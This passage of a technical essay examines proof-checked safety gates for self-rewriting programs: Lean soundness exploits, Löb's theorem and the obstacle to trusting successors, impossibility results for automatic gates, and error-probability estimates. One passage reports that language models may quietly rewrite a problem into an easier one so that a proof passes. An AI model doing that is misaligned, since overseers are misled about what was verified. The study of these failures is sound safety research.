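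*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a related mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and Anthropic has announced a complete formalisation in 13 million lines of Lean. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits presented a "proof" that fits in a screenshot, beside marks showing that Lean had accepted it.

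The trick used a function that extracts a piece of a string. For a piece at an impossibly distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled version returned the entire string. Lean normally works only with the definition, but it also offers a faster method that runs the compiled code and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. The proof used both methods to show that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and Fermat's theorem followed from that contradiction.

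Trail of Bits emphasised that this was not a bug in the kernel. Every step was valid, but one of the axioms was false. Lean's list of the axioms behind the result contains the three standard ones and a fourth that stands for trust in the compiler. So the proof established only that Fermat's theorem holds if the compiled code matches its definition, and it didn't. Lean's developers fixed the memory error behind the function's behaviour about three hours after the report, and the remaining difference between code and definition within five days.

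Language models can introduce another kind of error. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that a model may rewrite a problem into one that is easier to prove, without proving that the two are equivalent. The kernel then checks the proof only against the rewritten problem.

The remedies differ from those for a faulty kernel:

| Case | Is the derivation valid? | What would expose the problem |
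|---|---|---|
| Collatz disproof | No | A checker without either flaw |
| "1 = 0" on the screen | Yes | Reading the printed formula back into the system |
| Short proof of Fermat's theorem | Yes, from a false axiom | Reading the list of axioms |
| Rewritten problem | Yes | Comparing the statement with the original |

A proof gate can carry out most of these comparisons without a human reader. Schmidhuber's *check()* already tests whether the last theorem in a proof has the form of the target theorem, so a misleading display does not affect the result. But this test is not enough if the proof searcher can add its own definitions. The searcher could define a function called u to be 1 for the new software and 0 for the old, then prove a theorem that compares the two values. The gate therefore has to compare the theorem and every definition it uses with a copy of the target theorem and its definitions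 that the searcher cannot change. It also has to accept only axioms from a fixed list.

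## Whether the checker's soundness can itself be proved

A proof checker is a program, so people can try to prove that it has no bugs like those found in Lean in 2026. Anyone who wants to believe a theorem because a checker accepted it has to answer two questions:

- Does the code implement the logic, so that it accepts only valid proofs?
- Does the logic prove only truths?

Premise 5 is only about the code, and a proof can in principle settle it, as it can for a sorting program. The question about the logic is harder, because no consistent logic that includes basic arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true.

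### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Let T be a logic that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. We write T ⊢ φ to mean that T proves the statement φ. Because proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, T can express the statement "T proves φ", written □φ. The sign ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ means that T is consistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states:

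If T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

In words, a consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem (1955) is more general:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it already proves φ. The derivation uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, since T can verify the proof step by step.
- (b) T proves that □(φ → χ) and □φ together imply □χ, since anyone can join the two proofs.
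- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ, which is fact (a) stated inside T.

Now suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Gödel's method of self-reference provides a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. So L amounts to "if T proves L, then φ". The argument runs as follows:

1. Assume □L. Since L is equivalent to □L → φ, fact (b) gives □(□L → φ).
2. Fact (c) gives □□L.
3. From these two, fact (b) gives □φ, and the supposition □φ → φ then gives φ.
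4. T can carry out steps 1 to 3, so T ⊢ □L → φ.
5. That is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L, and fact (a) gives T ⊢ □L.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T ⊢ φ.

Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is ⊥. If T proved ¬□⊥, it would also prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥. Likewise, if T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every statement and so be inconsistent.

The limit applies to proofs that nobody has seen yet, not to a specific proof already given. If a given string is a proof of φ, T can prove φ by the same steps; otherwise, T can prove that the string is not a proof of φ.

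A stronger logic can prove that T is sound. One such logic adds to T the axiom □φ → φ for every φ, where □ still refers to the original T. But the stronger logic cannot prove its own soundness, and anyone who doubts T has at least as much reason to doubt a logic that contains it. Even a proof of T's consistency in T would not reassure a doubter, since an inconsistent logic proves everything, including its own consistency.

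### What verified checkers prove

Harrison's 2006 paper on the self-verification of HOL Light separates the same two questions. HOL Light is a proof assistant whose kernel has only about 400 lines of code. Harrison used HOL Light itself for the verification, and because of Gödel's theorem he had to make the logic doing the proving stronger than the logic under examination. He did this in two ways:

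| Logic used for the proof | Logic proved consistent |
|---|---|
| HOL Light | HOL Light without its axiom that an infinite set exists |
| HOL Light with an added axiom that a much larger infinite set exists | HOL Light |

He verified a detailed model of the kernel rather than the actual code, and left out the part that lets users define new constants and types. The omission matters because definitions are a common source of bugs. For instance, the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited how Lean's kernel handled a definition.

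Verifying a checker with itself can provide some evidence that it is sound, even though a faulty checker could accept a false proof of its own correctness. Such a proof would have to use the fault, and someone who honestly tries to show that each rule is valid is more likely to get stuck at the faulty one and so discover it. This evidence is weaker if the proof came from an automated search that exploits any available bug.

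Candle, a version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, extends the proof to the code that runs. They compiled it with CakeML, the verified compiler described earlier, and proved that every theorem the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light. The proof also covers definitions. It assumes that there is a model of set theory large enough to interpret that logic, and that the processor and the operating system behave as described. They carried out the proof in HOL4, a related system whose kernel has no such proof.

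Rocq has a more complicated logic. When Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues published a verified type checker for it in 2020, as part of the MetaCoq project, they wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in the official kernel. Their checker left out some of Rocq's features, including modules. They also had to assume normalization, which means that evaluating any well-typed expression eventually ends, because the checker compares expressions by evaluating them. Normalization implies that Rocq's logic is consistent, since a fully evaluated proof of False would have a form that the rules do not allow. So by Gödel's theorem, Rocq cannot prove normalization for its whole logic unless that logic is inconsistent.

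Mario Carneiro wrote the proof checker lean4lean in Lean so that people could use Lean to prove theorems about it. His 2024 paper reported that lean4lean could check all of Lean's main mathematical library and took 20 to 50% longer than the official kernel, but described only the first steps towards a proof of correctness. Writing a checker in a language that allows verification does not by itself remove bugs; lean4lean, for example, inherited one from the official kernel.

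Candle is the most encouraging of these examples for a proof gate with a simple logic. It still depends on assumptions about set theory and hardware, but not on a large body of unverified checking code.

### Approving a successor

Suppose the lookup program could replace its proof searcher with a faster one that uses the same logic, T, and the same gate. Most people would approve the change, reasoning that the new program will rewrite itself only if T proves that the rewrite is an improvement, and that whatever T proves is true, so all its rewrites will be improvements.

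The old program cannot use this argument, because it reasons in T. It would need to prove □φ → φ for statements about rewrites that nobody has proposed yet. If φ is "rewrite 17 is an improvement", for example, then by Löb's theorem T can prove □φ → φ only if it can prove φ. The old program would therefore have to find the new searcher's proofs in advance.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem using agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar ones in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The problem is now known as the Löbian obstacle.

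*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a compact version. Its agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a "suggester", a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof, and if it is invalid, the agent takes the default action.

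Now let the proposed action install a successor of the same design. Three statements together imply that it is at least as good as the default:

1. The action will install the successor, whose later choices then determine expected utility.
2. If the successor always took its own default action, the result would be at least as good as the present default.
3. Whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its own default.

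The first two are about the environment and may be easy to prove. The third is true if the successor's logic is sound, because the successor departs from its default only when it has a proof. But if T could prove the required soundness principle about itself, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that no possible action is worse than the successor's default.

### The button that nobody presses

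If a designer adds the missing principle as an axiom, so that T asserts its own soundness, the resulting logic is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares use an example called the procrastination paradox to show what can go wrong.

An agent's only goal is that someone presses a button, and it does not matter when. At each step the agent either presses the button or does nothing, in which case it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It can then argue as follows:

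1. If it does nothing now, its successor at the next step will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed later.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Either way the button gets pressed, so doing nothing now is fine.

The agent does nothing, and the same argument applies at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button. Each postponement relies on the next one being justified.

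With ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the argument fails at its second step, so the agent takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the obstacle is what prevents the paradox in ZFC. Any repair that gives an agent more trust in its successors must not bring the paradox back.

### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest repair is a descending chain of logics. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with added axioms stating that Tₙ is sound. A program that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the program reaches T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way. Starting from T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ allows more rewrites, but still a finite number. Each successor also has a weaker logic than its predecessor, so it may be unable to prove that some modifications are beneficial even though its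 predecessor could have. Proving that all the logics in the chain are consistent requires assuming more than ZFC, for example that a very large kind of infinite set exists.

A more promising repair restricts the statements for which a program trusts its successor. Fallenstein showed in 2013 that there is an infinite sequence of sound logics in which each proves the next one trustworthy for statements of the form

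for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ),

where a program can calculate whether ψ(k, ℓ) is true for any given k and ℓ. One example is "for every time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world before ℓ" in a computable environment. A program that uses these logics can keep approving successors indefinitely.

The drawback is that the target theorem must have this form. Fallenstein and Soares show that the theorem can take this form if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, later rewards count for less, and all the quantities are computable. The new program then earns at least as much as the old one over an infinite future exactly when, for every pair of times m and n, the new program's reward up to m plus the largest reward possible after m is at least the old program's reward up to n. Each pair can be checked with a finite calculation.

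Schmidhuber's strict target theorem, which requires more reward rather than at least as much, does not have this form. A designer could get around this by requiring a fixed minimum gain, such as 0.001. The statement that someone will eventually press the button also lacks this form, because no finite observation can refute it, although waiting longer may confirm it. The restriction therefore excludes the argument for procrastination.

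Another approach is to reason with probabilities instead of certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason this way. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties over time. Such an agent no longer has a proof that its successor is beneficial, so a proof gate would have to accept something else. Using probabilities also does not automatically remove the procrastination paradox. Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic logic to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but according to Fallenstein and Soares, it is subject to the paradox in almost the same form.

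Limiting the length of proofs is not enough to avoid Löb's theorem, because a version of the theorem also holds for reasoners with bounded memory and time.

### Does the Gödel machine meet the obstacle?

The Gödel machine's target theorem only compares two utilities and does not include the claim that the machine's axiom system is sound in general. This is the best reason to think that the machine avoids the obstacle, and for some rewrites it does.

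Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine does not escape this problem. They describe it as an agent whose default action is to remain a Gödel machine. Both sides of the target theorem's inequality therefore include the effects of later rewrites, and proving it may require reasoning about proofs that nobody has found yet. The machine cannot prove that its logic is consistent, so it cannot rule out that the old searcher could prove anything, including the target theorem for the best possible program.

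This matters in a variant of the lever machine. Suppose 1,000 cycles remain, the machine can earn between 0 and 3 per cycle, and its present software earns 1. Switching takes no time, any later rewrite takes at least one cycle to arrive, and the machine cannot prove anything about which later rewrites a searcher will accept.

| Proposed rewrite | Provable range if it switches | Provable range if it waits | Can it prove the target theorem? |
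|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 2 per cycle and keeps the searcher | 2 to 2,999 | 1 to 2,998 | No |
| Earns 2 per cycle and deletes the searcher | 2,000 | 1 to 2,998 | No |
| Earns 3 per cycle and deletes the searcher | 3,000 | 1 to 2,998 | Yes |

The rewrite in the last row needs no assumption about soundness, because no later discovery could make up for the lost cycle. Fallenstein and Soares write that the machine could not prove any action strictly better than its default. That rewrite is an exception, but most useful rewrites are more like the one in the first row.

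Even if both futures contain the same searcher, its mistakes cancel out only if the rewrite leaves the search unaffected. Schmidhuber notes that the same proof technique may produce different proofs if it starts at a different time, because it can read inputs that have changed. A faster lookup could therefore lead the searcher to a different next rewrite.

Schmidhuber also observes that a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life, so results about infinite domains matter less. He is discussing Rice's theorem, but the point partly applies here too. If the inputs are predictable, the axioms allow the machine to prove step by step what its searcher will do. Such a proof could take as long as the search it describes, so it would help only over short periods.

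The machine also can't avoid the problem by assigning a probability of 99.9% to its own consistency. The expected value in its utility function averages over what the environment may do, and consistency is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on the environment.

The obstacle therefore affects many Gödel machine rewrites that keep a proof searcher, but not every rewrite. It makes the machine miss improvements but never makes an accepted proof false. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and adds that humans cannot do much either if no proof exists. But people who believe that T is sound can approve the faster searcher using the simple argument above, which the machine cannot prove in T.

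### A search that has to fail

Löb's theorem limits gates that require proofs, but the result in the October 2026 paper by Moser and colleagues applies to every automatic gate that always halts. The first section described the paper's candidate, which does the opposite of what the gate's verdict implies. One might hope to avoid this problem by requiring the procedure only to find one improvement in any list that contains one, rather than to judge every candidate.

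Moser and colleagues prove that this is impossible too. Their searcher, S, receives the present program p and the code of a program E that produces a list of candidates. S must always halt and return either a candidate from the list or "none". As before, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let p output 0. The construction is as follows:

1. Write a candidate q that runs S on p and E. If S returns the first candidate on E's list, q outputs 0. Otherwise, q outputs 1.
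2. Write E so that the first candidate on its list is q and all the others are p.
3. These definitions are circular, because q contains the code of E, and E produces q. Kleene's recursion theorem resolves the circle by guaranteeing that a program can use its own complete code. E can therefore build a q that contains E.
4. If S returns q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p. S has accepted a change that is not an improvement.
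5. If S returns p or "none", then q outputs 1. The list contained an improvement, and S missed it.

Moser and colleagues show that, for a gate that judges single candidates, the argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and takes at least two comparable values. They have checked the main theorems in Lean.

Making the gate random does not help if it halts after every sequence of coin flips and errs with probability at most one third, because a deterministic program can simulate all the sequences and take the majority verdict. Hiding the gate's code may prevent an attacker from constructing q, but a candidate on which the gate errs still exists. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a computable procedure that always halts.

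A proof gate with a sound logic accepts only improvements, but it misses infinitely many, for a reason that does not involve Löb's theorem. A program can list every change the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs. That list can't include every improvement, because some improvements replace a program that runs forever, and a complete list would identify every program that never outputs 1, which no program can do. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a program could add them to the list of accepted changes and produce the complete list that was just shown to be impossible.

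### What bounded evaluation restores

The guarantee holds again if the score depends only on what a program does within a fixed number of steps, the searcher S looks at a fixed number of candidates, and E has a time limit for producing each one. S can then run each candidate up to the step limit and return the first that scores higher than p. Any candidate S returns will raise the bounded score, and S will find such a candidate if there is one within these limits.

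The earlier construction now fails because q runs S as part of its own code. S may simulate many candidates for up to the full time limit each, so q cannot finish within that limit, and its bounded score is 0 whatever S decides. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

The restored guarantee is about the bounded score, and Moser and colleagues show that the true score can fall while the bounded score rises. Take ten tasks with a time limit. The first program solves all ten correctly but too slowly to count. Each rewrite makes one task fast enough and breaks another:

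| Rewrites accepted | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the five rewrites provably raises the bounded score, so the gate is correct, by its own measure, to accept them. Requiring proofs would not help if the target theorem used the same score. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would reveal tasks that the program used to solve slowly and no longer solves at all. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the source of the rewrites adapts to the schedule of these larger tests.

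## How much confidence a checked proof adds

A checked proof makes an improvement certain only if the proof's five premises are certain, and none of them is. Anyone who relies on a proof gate has to estimate how likely the premises are to hold and what would happen if one failed.

### The flawed-argument formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered scientific reports that put the probability of a catastrophe at, for example, one in a billion. Such a figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

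P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true, and ¬A means that A is false. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. P(X) is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Some reports claim that the catastrophe is impossible, so that P(X | A) is 0. A proof that a rewrite is beneficial makes a claim of this kind. Let A now mean that all five premises hold, and let X mean that the rewrite lowers expected utility, as the people concerned would measure it. If A is true, X is impossible, which leaves

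P(X) = P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

In general, doubts about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it, as Ord and colleagues accept. But a flaw can hardly lower an estimate that is already close to zero, and for a proof the estimate is exactly zero. Ord and colleagues also point out that no argument can fully allow for its own possible flaws, since that would take a further argument. P(A) therefore has to come from outside the proof.

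### Adding up the doubts

To keep the sum short, the table treats the machine model and the fault model as one premise. The probabilities are only illustrations.

| Premise | Probability that it holds | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The world model is true | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The utility function is the one wanted | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The machine runs as modelled, with faults inside the assumed limits | 0.999 | 0.001 |
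| The checker accepts only valid proofs | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The probability that at least one premise fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, 0.0611, however the failures are related. So all four premises hold with probability at least 0.9389. That probability is also at most 0.95, because all four can hold only if the utility function is right, which has probability 0.95. If the premises are independent, the probability that all four hold is about 0.9395.

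Most of the doubt comes from the weakest premise, which concerns the utility function. A perfect checker would raise the minimum confidence only from 0.9389 to 0.9390, while halving the doubt about the utility function would raise it to 0.9639.

P(X | ¬A), the chance that the rewrite is harmful if a premise fails, is harder to estimate. A false premise can be harmless. The lookup program's cache, for example, saved time even though the proof had assumed the wrong share of repeated requests. If half of all failures make the rewrite harmful, P(X) is at most 0.0611 × 0.5, or about 3.1%. If the rewrite would have had a 50% chance of doing harm without a proof, the proof has cut the risk to about a sixteenth of that. With a 6.11% chance that some premise fails, the rewrite is worth making only if the average loss when one does is less than about 15 times the proven gain.

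### Where the probabilities could come from

Ord and colleagues look for error rates in the historical record. They cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. They treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

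"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. In 1999, physicists estimated the risk that the RHIC, a particle collider in New York, would produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Their argument took about 30 steps and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is far larger than the risk they estimated.

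A proof checker could remove most of this 0.3%, but it could not have found the flaw that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom reported in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The argument had relied on the fact that natural collisions have not destroyed the Earth or the stars we see. But in a universe where such disasters are common, any observers would still live on one of the few surviving planets and see much the same evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the error was harmless.

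Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, so that a disaster can happen only if several of them fail together. For example, a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any microscopic black holes would decay, that if they didn't decay they would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that even if they could lose it, the survival of dense stars showed that they would not consume the Earth within its natural lifetime.

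For a rewrite, the second argument might be a trial run. Suppose the trial catches nine out of ten harmful rewrites but scores the results with the program's own utility function, so it misses every error in that function. The total doubt falls only from 0.0611 to 0.05 + 0.00111, and the chance of harm from 3.1% to 2.6%. A review by people who judge the results without using the utility function would address the larger doubt.

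### Selection among many candidates

The chance of harm after a failed premise also depends on how many bad candidates the gate has examined. Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidate rewrites. Ten are provably better than the current code, and the other 9,990 are worse. If the axioms are true and the checker is sound, only those ten can pass.

Now suppose one axiom is false and makes 0.5% of the bad candidates look provably better. About 50 bad rewrites pass along with the ten good ones, so five in six accepted rewrites are bad. The designer could easily miss this in testing, because the gate has a 61% chance of rejecting every candidate in a random sample of 100 bad ones.

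If b is the share of candidates that are better and provably so, and f is the share of bad candidates that pass, the share of accepted rewrites that are bad is

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + b].

With f at 0.5%, the result depends heavily on the quality of the candidates:

| Good candidates in 10,000 | Bad candidates accepted | Share of accepted rewrites that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 100 | 50 | 33% |
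| 1,000 | 45 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% |

With only ten good candidates, the gate would have to pass no more than about one in 99,000 bad candidates to keep the bad share of those that pass to 1%.

The effect disappears if the premises hold, because f is then 0 no matter how many candidates the gate examines. This is an advantage over a gate that relies on tests. The effect also disappears if a false axiom overstates the utility of the old and new code by the same amount, because no bad rewrite then looks better than the code it would replace.

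An unexpectedly quick success may be a sign that an axiom is false. If the gate checks the 10,000 candidates in random order, it reaches the first provable one after about 900 on average when the axioms are true, and after about 160 with the false axiom. To notice the difference, the designer needs some idea of how rare provable improvements should be.

This problem is related to the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) described in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When a decision is based on uncertain estimates, the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. This happens because a high estimate is more likely to contain a favourable error. In Smith and Winkler's example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with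 a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options get further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) upheld this finding in a correction to their original figures. The disappointment disappears when one option is so far ahead that errors cannot change the choice.

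The remedy in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* is to rank options by Bayesian estimates, which combine each new estimate with what was already known about options of that type. The calculation for the proof gate similarly combines the gate's error rate of 0.5% with the knowledge that only one candidate in a thousand is good. However, a false axiom can do more damage than the errors in Smith and Winkler's example, because it can favour many candidates at once.

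### A thousand rewrites in a row

A program that keeps rewriting itself risks making an unsound change each time. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsound, the chance that 1,000 rewrites are all sound is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Suppose instead that the only possible source of error is one axiom on which every proof relies. If the axiom has a 0.1% chance of being false, and every rewrite is unsound if it is, the chance that all 1,000 are sound is 99.9%.

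| | Independent errors | One shared axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 10 rewrites are all sound | 99% | 99.9% |
| Chance that 100 rewrites are all sound | 90% | 99.9% |
| Chance that 1,000 rewrites are all sound | 37% | 99.9% |
| Average number of unsound rewrites in 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of unsound rewrites if the axiom is false | – | 1,000 |

The average number of bad rewrites is the same in both cases, but the risks are very different. If errors are independent, the program will probably make a mistake or two, which it may be able to undo. If the proofs share an axiom, it will almost certainly make none, but there is a small chance that every rewrite is bad.

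An error shared by all the rewrites is easier to find than an error in just one. If people carefully examine ten of the 1,000 rewrites, they will notice a false axiom that has spoiled all of them, provided they can recognise a bad rewrite. If only one rewrite is bad, there is a 1% chance that it is among the ten they examine.

In practice, a program faces both independent and shared errors. Errors caused by stray particles are mostly independent, whereas a wrong utility function affects every rewrite. Correlated flaws in proof checkers fall between the two, because a bug matters only for proofs that rely on it.

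### Error rates that have to fall

If the program keeps rewriting itself indefinitely, independent errors at a constant rate of 0.1% make an unsound rewrite practically inevitable. To avoid this, the error rate has to fall quickly enough for the sum of the rates to stay finite. If the nth rewrite has an error rate of 0.001/n², the rates add up to about 0.0016, so the chance of ever making an unsound rewrite is at most 0.16%. This bound holds even if the errors are not independent. A rate of 0.001/n falls too slowly, because the sum grows without limit.

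Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, turns this into one of two conditions for a safety gate. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts a modification at step n if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts one if it is safe. The conditions are:

- Σ δₙ < ∞, so that the total risk is limited
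- Σ TPRₙ = ∞, so that the gate does not in effect stop accepting modifications

The condition on risk only makes the probability of never accepting an unsafe modification greater than zero, as Scrivens correctly states in the introduction. Elsewhere, Scrivens writes that the condition makes the system "almost surely safe", which would require a probability of one. Rates that add up to no more than 0.01 would be enough for 99% confidence.

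The main theorem applies to gates that classify modifications by a few measured features. It assumes that safe and unsafe modifications overlap in those features, so that any region with some safe modifications also contains unsafe ones. If δₙ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some constant c and some p above 1, the true positive rates also have a finite sum, so the gate cannot meet both conditions.

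An example with a million steps shows why. Suppose each modification receives a safety score, and the scores of safe and unsafe modifications follow normal distributions whose averages are one standard deviation apart. The designer allows a total risk of 1:

1. Spread evenly, this allows a δ of one in a million at each step.
2. The gate must therefore set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score.
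3. The threshold is then 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe score, and only about 87 safe modifications in a million exceed it.

A verifier that never accepts an unsafe modification and recognises half of the safe ones would accept 500,000.

The theorem assumes continuous parameters and distributions that stay the same over time. It also does not cover rates that have a finite sum but fall more slowly than the theorem requires. Scrivens shows that, even in that case, a classifier accepts very few safe modifications over any practical period. "Utility" here is the number of safe modifications accepted, whether or not they improve anything.

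The comparison favours verifiers partly because Scrivens defines a sound verifier as one that accepts only safe modifications, which makes δ zero. A real verifier's premises may fail. If it wrongly accepted one unsafe modification in 10,000, it could accept 100 of them in a million steps, a hundred times the allowance in the example.

The verifier in the paper accepts any modification within a certain distance of parameters already known to be safe. It calculates this distance from the safety margin and a limit on how quickly changing the parameters can reduce that margin. A classifier that used distance as a feature could apply the same rule. The theorem doesn't cover such a classifier because safe and unsafe modifications don't overlap at short distances. The verifier's advantage therefore comes from knowing a region that contains no unsafe modifications, and a proof is one way to obtain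 that knowledge.

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model. The limit was an estimate, not a proven bound, because it came from measurements in 100 random directions, multiplied by five for safety. All 50 modifications tested within the permitted distance were safe. With 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about 6%. If the estimated limit were too low, the error could affect every later decision.

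### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) makes the most famous case against relying on program proofs. It argues that a proof alone does little to make mathematicians believe a theorem. They come to trust the theorem as colleagues discuss the proof, referees read it, and others restate, generalise and use the result. Without that process, errors survive. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

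They argued that program proofs could never go through this process, because such proofs are long and shallow and nobody wants to read them. People would have to accept them on blind faith or not at all. They thought it impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for real work. They predicted that if someone did build an automatic verifier and gave it a real program, "The message will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

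That prediction was wrong. Developers have verified compilers, operating system kernels and cryptographic libraries. Testers have found few errors inside the proved parts of such software, including CompCert, lean-zip and the three distributed systems Fonseca studied. Confidence in these proofs does not depend on anyone reading them line by line. One of De Millo and colleagues' own examples supports formal checking. An American and a Japanese group had published contradictory results in topology, and neither could find a mistake in the other's proof. If both had written formal proofs, a sound checker would have rejected at least one of them.

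Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that it made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification. In his view, it presented a choice between sensible engineering without any verification and the unrealistic hopes of verification's most naive supporters.

Some of De Millo and colleagues' observations have held up well. They pointed out that the step from an informal requirement to a formal specification must be informal, and many of the errors people later found in verified systems were in specifications and assumptions. They also insisted that a program and its specification must have independent origins, a requirement that a program searching for its own rewrites cannot meet.

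They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so that any failure is massive. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, who had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program to be verified. In the formula, a proof may lower P(¬A) while the missing safeguards raise the damage if A is false. A proof gate could produce this effect automatically, as when the lookup program deleted the checksums its axioms made redundant.

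They also saw no reason to believe that verifying a modified program is easier than verifying the original, even if only one line has changed. This objection applies directly to self-modification, but it is too pessimistic for programs made of parts with separate specifications. If the rest of the lookup program relies only on the search returning the right record, its correctness proofs still hold after the search changes from linear scan to binary search, though proofs about running time have to be redone. A rewrite that changes the specifications between parts may require repeating most of the verification.

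A proof gate can also benefit from the social process that De Millo and colleagues described. People can read, discuss and test the axioms, the utility function and the checker, which all the proofs share, without reading the proof of every rewrite. People found the bugs in Lean this way, by using and attacking a program that many others relied on. A rewrite that replaces one of these shared parts discards the confidence built up by years of such scrutiny, even if the program has proved that the replacement is beneficial.
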